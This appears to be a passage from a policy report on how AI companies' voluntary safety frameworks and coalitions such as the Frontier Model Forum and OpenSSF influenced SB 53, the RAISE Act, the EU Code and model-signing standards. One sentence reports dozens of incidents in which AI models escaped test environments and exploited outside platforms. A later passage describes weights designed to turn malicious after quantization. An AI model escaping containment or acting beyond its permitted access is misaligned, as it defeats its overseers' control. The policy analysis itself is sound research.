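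California's SB 53 is a statute that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would have imposed fines of up to $30 million (Mintz 2025) and banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with California's, word for word, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The final act follows SB 53 closely but keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

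| | Seoul commitments | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own for four listed risks | Each company sets its own for catastrophic risk, which the statute defines | As in SB 53 |
| Evaluation | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | State-of-the-art tests, and a report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a summary of the risk assessment with each new model | As in SB 53 |
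| Outside assessment | Consider it "as appropriate" | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose how far third parties took part | As in SB 53 |
| Incident reports to government | No duty | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Release | Do not deploy if the risk stays above the threshold | Go ahead only if the company finds the risks acceptable | Explain how the assessment affects the decision | As in SB 53 |

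All four texts leave the developer to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. None contains a line like OpenAI's about helping a novice. The lawmakers added a description of the harm to prevent. California defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, which is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The EU Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The last item is evidence that the drafters did more than copy the companies, because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories three months before the Code was finished.

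SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must assess whether internal use could cause a catastrophe and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature exempted both these assessments and incident reports from the state's public records law, so researchers studying whether the statute changes companies' conduct will have to rely on what the state chooses to publish.

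The American laws fall furthest short of many experts' recommendations on outside assessment. A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing its use of third parties, even if that use is slight. An earlier draft would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The more demanding EU Code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

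The duty to report incidents is the clearest addition by lawmakers. The Seoul commitments and the early company frameworks did not oblige companies to notify a public authority by a fixed deadline. California's deadlines were already in the bill when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed it in September 2025. The FMF's brief on incident reporting came out in May 2026, too late to have influenced them.

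SB 53 weakened the Seoul promise about release but made the rest of a developer's framework enforceable. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may still change the framework, including any threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes material changes within 30 days and gives its reasons.

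CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills, the EU's rules and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, also found that the broad outlines were converging but that governments still differed on definitions and on which developers to cover.

### What the FMF added

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". The dates don't support this if "pioneering" means inventing the frameworks. Anthropic published its framework 14 months before the FMF's first brief on the subject. By August 2024, METR had compared the published policies and listed their common elements, three months before the FMF published its own list of components. Anthropic and OpenAI co-founded the FMF, but they wrote their policies as individual companies, as did Google DeepMind.

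The FMF might instead have helped the frameworks to spread, but the deadline in the Seoul commitments better explains when companies published them. Three FMF members published frameworks in February 2025: Amazon and Meta, which had joined in May 2024, and Microsoft, a founding member that had gone 18 months without one. Three companies outside the FMF, Cohere, G42 and xAI, also published frameworks or drafts that month. All six had signed the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline of February 2025. The FMF's briefs may have made the members' frameworks better or more alike, but checking this would require comparing their drafts, which are private.

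The FMF's most distinctive work was on details that companies had settled separately. It held regular meetings of biosafety specialists from inside and outside its member companies, and drew on them to write three briefs. One, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts and those they should keep private. Another, from May 2025, describes what the FMF called an emerging consensus on the point at which a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such thresholds, but a shared description can still help because outsiders can't easily compare companies' test results when the companies use different terms. The four technical reports extended this effort to whole frameworks.

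These reports came too late to have supplied the EU Code's main structure. The Code's drafters published their third draft in March 2025, before the first technical report, and finished in July, before the report on third-party assessments. The November 2024 brief came out six days before the first draft, which left the drafters very little time to absorb it. FMF members could also comment on the drafts directly.

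The FMF does not appear in the documented history of SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025) that the bill's new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also traced key elements of the statute to the report and noted that the statute resembles the New York bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The experts who wrote the California report had, however, certainly read the companies' frameworks.

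SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. In the bill's findings, legislators also described publishing a framework as a best practice that major developers had already adopted voluntarily, though not consistently enough to protect the public. The statute does not name the FMF, but few other bodies could claim to express a consensus of frontier developers. A company could therefore cite an FMF report to show how it meets the requirement. It could also explain that it considered the report and did something else, since the statute requires it to describe its approach and does not make any outside document binding.

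Many of the EU Code's measures require the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A developer that did only what the FMF's members had agreed on might therefore fall short.

The evidence from American federal guidance is weaker. In September 2024 the FMF commented on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The agency had already written the draft, so the FMF could have influenced only the revisions.

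### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI influenced the same texts through its research and the careers of its staff. It grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied risks to humanity's long-term future. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, later moved to Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, an early senior researcher, went to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute.

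Peter Cihon's 2019 report *Standards for AI Governance*, written when the Centre was still part of the Oxford institute, made an early case for the approach that coalitions have since taken. Cihon argued that international standards could spread safe practices and build trust among competing countries and companies. He advised AI laboratories to learn how standards bodies work, join their committees and develop practices that the committees could later adopt. Laboratories have since done all of this, but companies in other industries routinely do much the same, so it would be hard to show that the laboratories acted because of the report.

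*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung of the Centre and 23 co-authors published in July 2023, has a stronger claim. It proposed that developers assess risks before releasing a model, let outsiders scrutinise it, base the release decision on the results and keep watching for new dangers. Governments would oversee standard-setting, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. The paper came out about three weeks before the FMF launched and two months before Anthropic's policy. It called self-regulation an important first step but said government intervention would be necessary.

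The Centre also gathered evidence that experts agreed on such practices. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 specialists at leading AI laboratories, universities and civil society groups, and 51 (55 per cent) replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what laboratories should do, and a majority agreed with each one. About 98 per cent agreed that laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits, restrict unsafe uses and have testers attack their models to find flaws.

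These percentages show agreement within a small, selected group. The Centre chose whom to invite, and people who already favoured safety measures may have been more likely to reply. On average, laboratory respondents were more favourable than those from universities and civil society, which suggests that the companies had little objection to the practices in principle. This does not show that they would accept a legal duty to follow them. Nearly everybody in the survey endorsed third-party audits in 2023, but California's legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 two years later.

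Staff and co-authors brought ideas into official drafting more directly. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the EU working group that wrote the Code's provisions on how companies should govern risk internally. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, advised on California's November 2026 proposals. Two other co-authors, Joslyn Barnhart and Yonadav Shavit, spoke at an FMF event on frameworks in Paris in February 2025, alongside METR's Chris Painter.

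*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, shows how closely connected the people in this field are. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published it. Two of its writers, Kevin Wei and Sophie Williams, were at the Centre, and Marta Ziosi had been a vice-chair of another EU working group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led California's expert group in 2025, worked on the guide before moving to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project moved to OpenAI.

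The same people move between companies, research institutes and government, so an idea can reach a statute without being cited. This movement also makes it harder to call the Centre's influence independent of the industry's. *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and those companies may have supported its proposals because their own staff had helped to write them. However, the Centre had published the main elements before the FMF existed.

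### The law in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also count Illinois among the states with a framework inspired by California's. Newsom had encouraged this by calling SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In Europe, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026.

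California's government already wants to strengthen its law. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists wider incident reporting, emergency powers to shut down a model, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, the bill on private verification that was still pending in April, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

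The November recommendations are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them once he takes office (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. The ASSURE Act (AB 1) would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to cover more companies and the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Another bill, SB 27, would limit how much computing power companies may devote to AI research and development.

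Congress has not passed a comparable law. In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bipartisan House bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors also wanted uniform national rules to replace differing state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

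Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the original, released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. It would set a federal floor, which states could exceed, and would treat recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals:

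- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need a licence before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and hold models to standards set by the government. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

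All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it by the second week of December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 must start again. The White House has acted without a statute, through its SI Force, which gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

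### Groundwork or a low ceiling

People who see voluntary practice as groundwork for law can point to how quickly SB 53 passed once it resembled what companies were already doing. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed much more, but a year later he signed SB 53, which required developers to publish and follow documents many of them already had. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this design as a way to use companies' expertise without simply trusting them. The law lets developers design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it, and that evidence can then support better rules. Without the existing frameworks, legislators would have had to invent a format and guess whether companies could use it.

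The same history can support the opposite conclusion, that companies' existing practice became the most a legislature could demand. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The best evidence for this view comes from New York, where the governor used California's text to replace a stricter one that the legislature had passed.

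Voluntary frameworks were one cause among several. Technology companies lobbied against stricter bills in both states, and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in the same week that Hochul made her proposal. A governor worried about either might have backed away from a stricter bill even if no company had written a framework. The European drafters worked from the same company policies and produced a more demanding text, so the policies alone did not determine how strict a government could be.

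The political limits on regulation also shifted quickly. All three federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift, and California's officials now want the state to write the standards. The officials justified their proposals by citing dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. These incidents, more than any new agreement among companies, seem to have made stricter rules politically possible. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start.

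## Technical uptake: OpenSSF and the signing of AI models

Safety frameworks leave companies free to decide what most of their promises mean, but outsiders can often check whether a company uses a specification by looking at published files. This makes the specification for signing AI models that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in 2025 a good test of how far a coalition's work spreads. A few large companies now sign models or sell tools that check them. Most of these companies helped write the specification, and there seems to be no count of how many public models are signed or how often anyone checks a signature.

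### How OpenSSF makes decisions

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, launched OpenSSF in August 2020. Its founding members included GitHub, Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Red Hat. OpenSSF took over several earlier efforts, among them the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which technology companies had funded after researchers in 2014 found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software.

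Under OpenSSF's charter, a company must be a corporate member of the Linux Foundation to join OpenSSF. The Linux Foundation holds OpenSSF's money and keeps 9 per cent of the first $1 million raised each year, and 6 per cent of anything above that, for administration. Besides the company seats described earlier, the Governing Board has one seat for the chair of the Technical Advisory Council, one for associate members and one for a person elected by the contributors. No group of related companies can cast more than two votes on the board or hold more than two voting seats on the council. Two companies reached the council limit in 2024, according to OpenSSF's list of members. Intel had two seats, and Microsoft had one directly and one through GitHub, which it owns.

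The AI/ML Security Working Group (ML stands for machine learning) adopted its charter on 4 March 2024. As with OpenSSF's other technical work, anyone can contribute. Contributors who earn the right to edit the group's code and documents become "collaborators", and the existing collaborators admit new ones by majority vote. If the group can't reach consensus on a decision, a majority of those attending decides, with one vote per member and at least half of the collaborators present. The group's lead can refer a deadlock to the Technical Advisory Council. The charter doesn't limit how many collaborators one company may have, so a company that pays several engineers to take part can gain more say than one that sends a single volunteer.

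The working group deals with the security of software and models, which is only one part of AI safety. Security here means stopping attackers from tampering with a model or the tools around it. Safety also covers what a model might do without any tampering, such as helping someone make a weapon or deceiving its users, so a developer could follow all of OpenSSF's advice and still release a dangerous model.

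### How model signing works

A model is usually a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Smaller files hold its settings and its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. Developers often download these folders from a model hub, a website where anyone can publish models. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group, explained on OpenSSF's podcast in July 2026 that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model is malicious, and that an uploader can give it a misleading name. Security researchers have demonstrated this risk by uploading malicious copies of Meta's Llama models to Hugging Face, the best-known hub.

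Signing a model and checking the signature takes five steps:

1. **Hash each file.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one.
2. **List the hashes in a manifest.** The manifest is a short document that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. **Sign the manifest.** The publisher uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature that only the holder of that key could have produced.
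4. **Publish the signature.** The manifest and signature go into a separate file next to the model, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. **Verify.** The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hashes of the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest.

Let H be the hash function and f₁ to fₙ the publisher's files. The manifest M pairs each file name with H(fᵢ), and the signature is s = Sign(private key, M). A downloaded copy passes only if s is valid for M under the public key and every downloaded file gᵢ satisfies H(gᵢ) = H(fᵢ).

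Signing a manifest, which lists all of a model's files, instead of signing each file separately prevents an attacker from combining correctly signed files from different versions of the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason for signing the whole list. A manifest also lets several processors hash different files at once, and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

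Publishers can sign with a stored key or with Sigstore, a free signing service that is also an OpenSSF project. A stored key may stay in use for years, so the publisher has to keep it secret and replace it when it expires. If somebody steals it, the publisher has to warn users, because the thief could sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Users also need a trustworthy way to get the public key. These tasks often go wrong in ordinary software. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that problems with public keys caused over 99 per cent of the signing failures in 2023 on Maven Central, the main source of Java packages.

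Sigstore removes the need to store a key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and the signing software creates a temporary key. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the account. The software signs the manifest and records the event in a public log. Anyone verifying the model checks that the certificate names the right account and that the log contains the entry. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign as its owner, but the log will show the signature. Google recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because everyone sees the same log and an attacker can't secretly show one victim a different version.

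### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory publishes a signed model with three files. An attacker breaks into the hub and changes one byte of the settings file, turning the number 4096 into 4097. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e…a90f | 7c1e…a90f | Match |
| config.json | 41d8…03be | e65a…9f17 | Mismatch |
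| tokenizer.json | b20f…77c4 | b20f…77c4 | Match |

A single mismatch makes verification fail, even though the other two files are intact. The attacker could try to hide the change by putting the new hash into the manifest, but then the laboratory's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid, so the user has to tell the software whose signature to expect. If the attacker deletes the signature, the user is protected only if their software refuses unsigned models.

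Red Hat ran a similar test on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2. The tester signed the model and verified it successfully, then deleted the model's settings file and ran the verification again. The tool reported a signature mismatch.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature protects files only from the moment of signing. Google promises users a trustworthy model only on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Maruseac mentioned interns who sabotaged one another's training runs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training resumes. If nobody noticed, the developer would sign the sabotaged model and it would pass every later signature check. The same would happen if an attacker had slipped harmful material into the training data.

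A signature also does not prove that a model behaves safely. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing but accepts that it "does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness". A publisher can sign claims along with the model, such as its score on a safety test. The user then knows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it, but the claim may still be false. The paper also asserts, without any legal argument, that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence". But proof of which company released a harmful model could help an injured person's lawyers as much as it helps the company.

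Many users also run files that the original developer never signed. To fit a model onto an ordinary computer, somebody usually quantizes it, which means storing each weight with less precision, such as about 4 bits instead of 16. The new files have different hashes, so the developer's signature does not cover them. A volunteer who makes the quantized version can sign it, but that signature only identifies the volunteer. To confirm that the quantized version came from the signed original, a third party would have to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

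Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether a third party could repeat the conversion that produces a quantized model. They examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of the 198 suitable for the study, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the computing environment in which someone made the file. This does not show that anyone tampered with them. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four better-documented repositories, but could not reproduce any of the main quantized files from the published information alone. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight matched exactly on one common type of processor. Better record-keeping could therefore solve much of the problem. It would not stop an attacker who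 designs the original weights to look harmless and turn malicious once someone quantizes them, because an honest conversion would still produce the malicious version.

Model signing can do only so much for the most capable models, because frontier developers mostly sell access to them and keep the weights private. People who use AI through a website or an app never receive the model files. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, points out that OpenSSF's method covers stored files but not training data or a model's answers. A company could quietly switch its customers to a weaker model, and the signature on the original would still be valid. Sharif proposes signing every answer as well. Developers can still use file signatures internally to check that the model on their servers is the one their safety team tested.

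### From version 1.0 to a specification

The working group released version 1.0 of its signing software on 4 April 2025, after about a year of development. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes a library and a command-line tool that work with models of any format or size. Maruseac worked at Google, Martin Sablotny and Daniel Major at NVIDIA, and Eoin Wickens at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. The same four people announced the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) in June 2025.

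Version 1.0 of the software was written in Python, but companies that package models for large server systems often prefer other programming languages. They can now use the specification to build their own tools. The need for a fixed format was already clear by April, because early adopters had begun using one of the group's experimental formats and version 1.0 broke compatibility with it.

OpenSSF's members mostly used existing technology. The manifest uses in-toto, an existing format for claims about software, and the signature file follows Sigstore's format even if the publisher signs with a stored key. Publishers could have used several other methods, and the Coalition for Secure AI compares half a dozen. Some produce large signatures or work poorly with very big models, and one ties the user to Amazon's cloud. OpenSSF's main contribution was to get rival companies to agree on one combination.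 Google or NVIDIA could have written a similar format alone, but other companies might have been slower to build on one that a competitor controlled.

Version 1.1 followed in October 2025 and added support for hardware security keys. In May 2026 the download page for OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* still labelled the software alpha, meaning an early test version, although the team had called version 1.0 its first stable release. By July, Maruseac had moved to OpenAI but still led the working group. He said version 1.2 would come out soon and that version 2 depended on reducing the number of files needed for signed claims. Each claim about a model currently needs its own file, so a model that has gone through many stages could have dozens. The group wants to put all the claims in a single file. Its first idea was to write one claim per line, but then someone could delete an inconvenient claim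 without anyone noticing.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac gives the start date as April and Sigstore gives it as July, but all three sources agree that NVIDIA signs its models. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and anyone can download a signature and check it. To do this, a customer has to install OpenSSF's tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's public certificate and run a command. NVIDIA doesn't say how many models it has signed or how many customers verify them. One of the signed models is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but the customer still has to trust that NVIDIA got the right files from Meta.

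Kaggle, a Google-owned hub, is a less certain case. In July 2025 OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) announced that the team had "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but went on to describe an experiment and a prototype. HiddenLayer wrote the same month that Kaggle and NVIDIA were "actively adopting" the specification. A year later Maruseac spoke of Kaggle signing models automatically as users upload them and checking the signatures on its own servers. He said the team had "been working with Kaggle" on this but gave no figures. The design is promising because uploaders would not have to do anything extra, but it is unclear how many Kaggle models are signed.

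Hugging Face matters more because of its size. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted signatures there in 2023, two years before OMS existed. Hugging Face lets users sign commits, which are individual sets of changes to a model's files. Of 2.02 million commits in the sample that year, about 1,240 had a signature, or less than 0.1 per cent, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. This is the closest thing to a measure of how many public models are signed, but it covers an older and weaker method. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for OMS. A researcher could produce one fairly easily by searching a hub for OMS signatures, which are separate files.

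Few tools verify signatures by default. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) concluded that publishers had begun to sign models in earnest but that checking a model when a server loads it "remains manual". Red Hat's commercial product, Trusted Artifact Signer, includes an automatic check, but only for workloads an administrator has marked. Kliukovkin has proposed building a check into KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of servers. Its community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and JAX, the frameworks developers use to build and run most models, will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification. He was still asking for volunteers to add signing to hubs, frameworks and download tools such as Ollama.

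How much delay checking a model adds depends on when it is done. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage of a very large model's life, and proposes using graphics chips. Kliukovkin measured a narrower case, the delivery of a model to a server. Checking the files after the download finished increased delivery time by up to 53 per cent, but hashing them as they arrived increased it by less than 0.1 per cent, so speed is a weak reason for not checking a model once, when it arrives.

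Nearly all of these adopters contributed to the specification. Google and NVIDIA employed three of the four people who announced it, and in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues also thanked contributors at Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. NVIDIA's signatures show that a company followed through on its own work, which is more than most coalitions can demonstrate, but they are not uptake in the stricter sense of use by outsiders. The best candidate for outside use is the KServe proposal, because Kliukovkin is an independent researcher, but it is only a proposal.

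### CoSAI, NIST and the law

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, is an industry coalition that shares practices for protecting AI systems from attack. It does not cover safety, bias, privacy or misinformation. Its governing board approved the paper recommending OMS on 29 September 2025, three months after the specification came out.

Many of the same people belong to both coalitions, so this endorsement is less independent than it looks. Maruseac was one of the paper's five editors, and Sablotny and Wickens were contributors. Jay White of Microsoft, who led the part of CoSAI that wrote the paper, also helped lead OpenSSF's working group and sat on CoSAI's board, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024). The section on NVIDIA's experience encourages every publisher to adopt OMS. CoSAI also had editors from Thomson Reuters, which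 buys and uses models as well as building products with them, so the paper reflects somewhat wider support. The paper is only advice, since OASIS classes it as outside its standards track.

The link to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is weaker. OpenSSF (2024) announced in February 2024 that it had joined the Commerce Department's consortium on AI safety, which NIST ran. Membership gave OpenSSF a chance to present its ideas, but the announcement came more than a year before OMS existed. No law or NIST guidance appears to name the specification, and the EU's AI Act, which dates from 2024, predates it. Sharif mentions OpenSSF's signing in his proposal, mainly to explain why it is not enough. He submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but anyone may submit a draft, and the task force has not adopted his.

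OMS might still become part of the law indirectly, through a general security requirement or fast-track adoption as an ISO standard, but for now its authority comes from the companies that use it.

### Older tools and agent protocols

OpenSSF's older work shows that uptake can be hard to measure even after several years. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a software producer protects the process that turns source code into a finished program. At the higher levels, the producer must supply signed evidence of how it built the program. Scorecard checks open-source projects for good security habits and gives each project a score. Anyone can run it on a public project without asking the maintainers, so the number of scored projects is weak evidence of how many maintainers have changed their habits.

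Schorlemmer and colleagues examined whether several events, including the publication of SLSA in June 2021, led more people to sign their software. They saw no effect from SLSA or any other new standard they considered. The test was a little unfair to SLSA, which covers much more than signatures, and the researchers looked only for changes within six months. Sigstore's later history is more encouraging. Sigstore reports that the Mac software manager Homebrew adopted signed records based on its tools in May 2024, followed by PyPI, the main source of Python packages, in November 2024 and Maven Central in January 2025. In these cases the operators of the distribution system made the decision, so nobody had to persuade programmers one by one.

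The Linux Foundation also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, announced in December 2025, which holds shared tools for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect an AI application to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for a text file that tells coding agents how to work on a particular project, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

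MCP spread much faster than model signing. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and by April 2025 both OpenAI and Google had said they would support it. The foundation did not exist yet, so it played no part in this. It can offer some assurance that Anthropic will not change the protocol to suit itself, which may keep rivals using it. Security work came afterwards. OpenSSF's working group now has a separate project, SAFE-MCP, on securing agents, and Maruseac wants to extend model signing to AGENTS.md files, because an attacker who alters an agent's instructions can change what the agent does.

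### Do specifications spread when adopters gain at once?

One explanation for the difference is that people adopt a specification quickly if it benefits them immediately. A company that writes one MCP connector for its database can offer it to users of several AI assistants straight away, even if no one else adopts the protocol that week. By contrast, a developer who verifies a model benefits only if someone has tampered with the files. Usually, verification succeeds and the developer uses the model as before. NVIDIA has a more immediate reason to sign models, since it presents signing as part of the secure platform it sells to businesses. Such incentives may explain why publishers have adopted signing faster than users have adopted verification.

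Evidence from ordinary software suggests that requirements and defaults matter more. In 2023, programmers signed 97.1 per cent of the files Schorlemmer and colleagues sampled on Maven Central, a Java registry that has required signatures since 2005, compared with 1.0 per cent on Docker Hub, which distributes packaged applications, and 0.2 per cent on PyPI. Differences in how much programmers benefit from signing probably don't explain so large a gap. Small changes by the registries also had visible effects. Signing fell on PyPI after its managers removed encouragement to sign from parts of the website, and rose on Docker Hub after a redesign that displayed more information about where packages came from. There was no clear change on any of the registries after the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which hackers reached thousands of organisations through a tampered software update, although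 the attack should have made the benefits of signing obvious.

These comparisons can't prove cause and effect, because the registries serve different communities and the researchers could not assign programmers to them at random. But the gap between Maven Central and the rest is so large that other differences are unlikely to explain most of it. Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that, outside Maven Central, a package was about 40 times as likely to be signed if an earlier version had been. This suggests that getting started is the main obstacle, although it may partly reflect that some programmers care more about security than others.

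Maven Central requires signatures, but about a quarter of those on it in 2023 failed verification, mostly because the keys had expired or nobody could find them. If many users had been checking, they would have complained, and the programmers would have had a reason to fix their keys. Docker Hub had few signatures but no invalid ones, because its built-in tool does not let people sign incorrectly. For AI models, the best arrangement would probably be for hubs to sign every upload automatically and for frameworks to check the signatures before loading. OpenSSF can supply the software for this, but Hugging Face, Kaggle and the maintainers of PyTorch decide whether to switch it on.

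## Committee records: how coalition texts become formal standards

A coalition that wants more authority than its members can give it may offer its text to a formal standards organisation. Two Linux Foundation specifications became international standards this way with little change. By contrast, coalition bodies hardly appear in the record of the main formal standards for AI itself. Company employees edited many of those standards, and national delegations voted on them.

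### How SC 42 and JTC 21 work

ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, set up a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. In June 2021 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC founded their own AI committee, JTC 21. The voting members of both are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A company takes part by joining a national body. That body settles the country's position in a "mirror committee" and nominates experts to the working groups that draft the text.

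An international standard begins as a proposal for a new project. Two-thirds of the national bodies that vote must support it, and at least four or five, depending on the size of the committee, must promise to supply experts. An editor and a working group then write a working draft, which becomes a committee draft once it is ready for all the national bodies to comment on. After revision, the national bodies vote on a Draft International Standard. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's active members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the experts make technical changes after that, a final draft goes to another vote, which allows only editorial corrections. Newberry (2023), in *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*, puts the whole process at 24 to 36 months.

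JTC 21 can adopt an SC 42 standard or write its own. If it writes its own, the draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment through the national body, and then to a formal vote. National members must publish an approved European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it, neither of which ISO requires.

### The benefit of a harmonised standard

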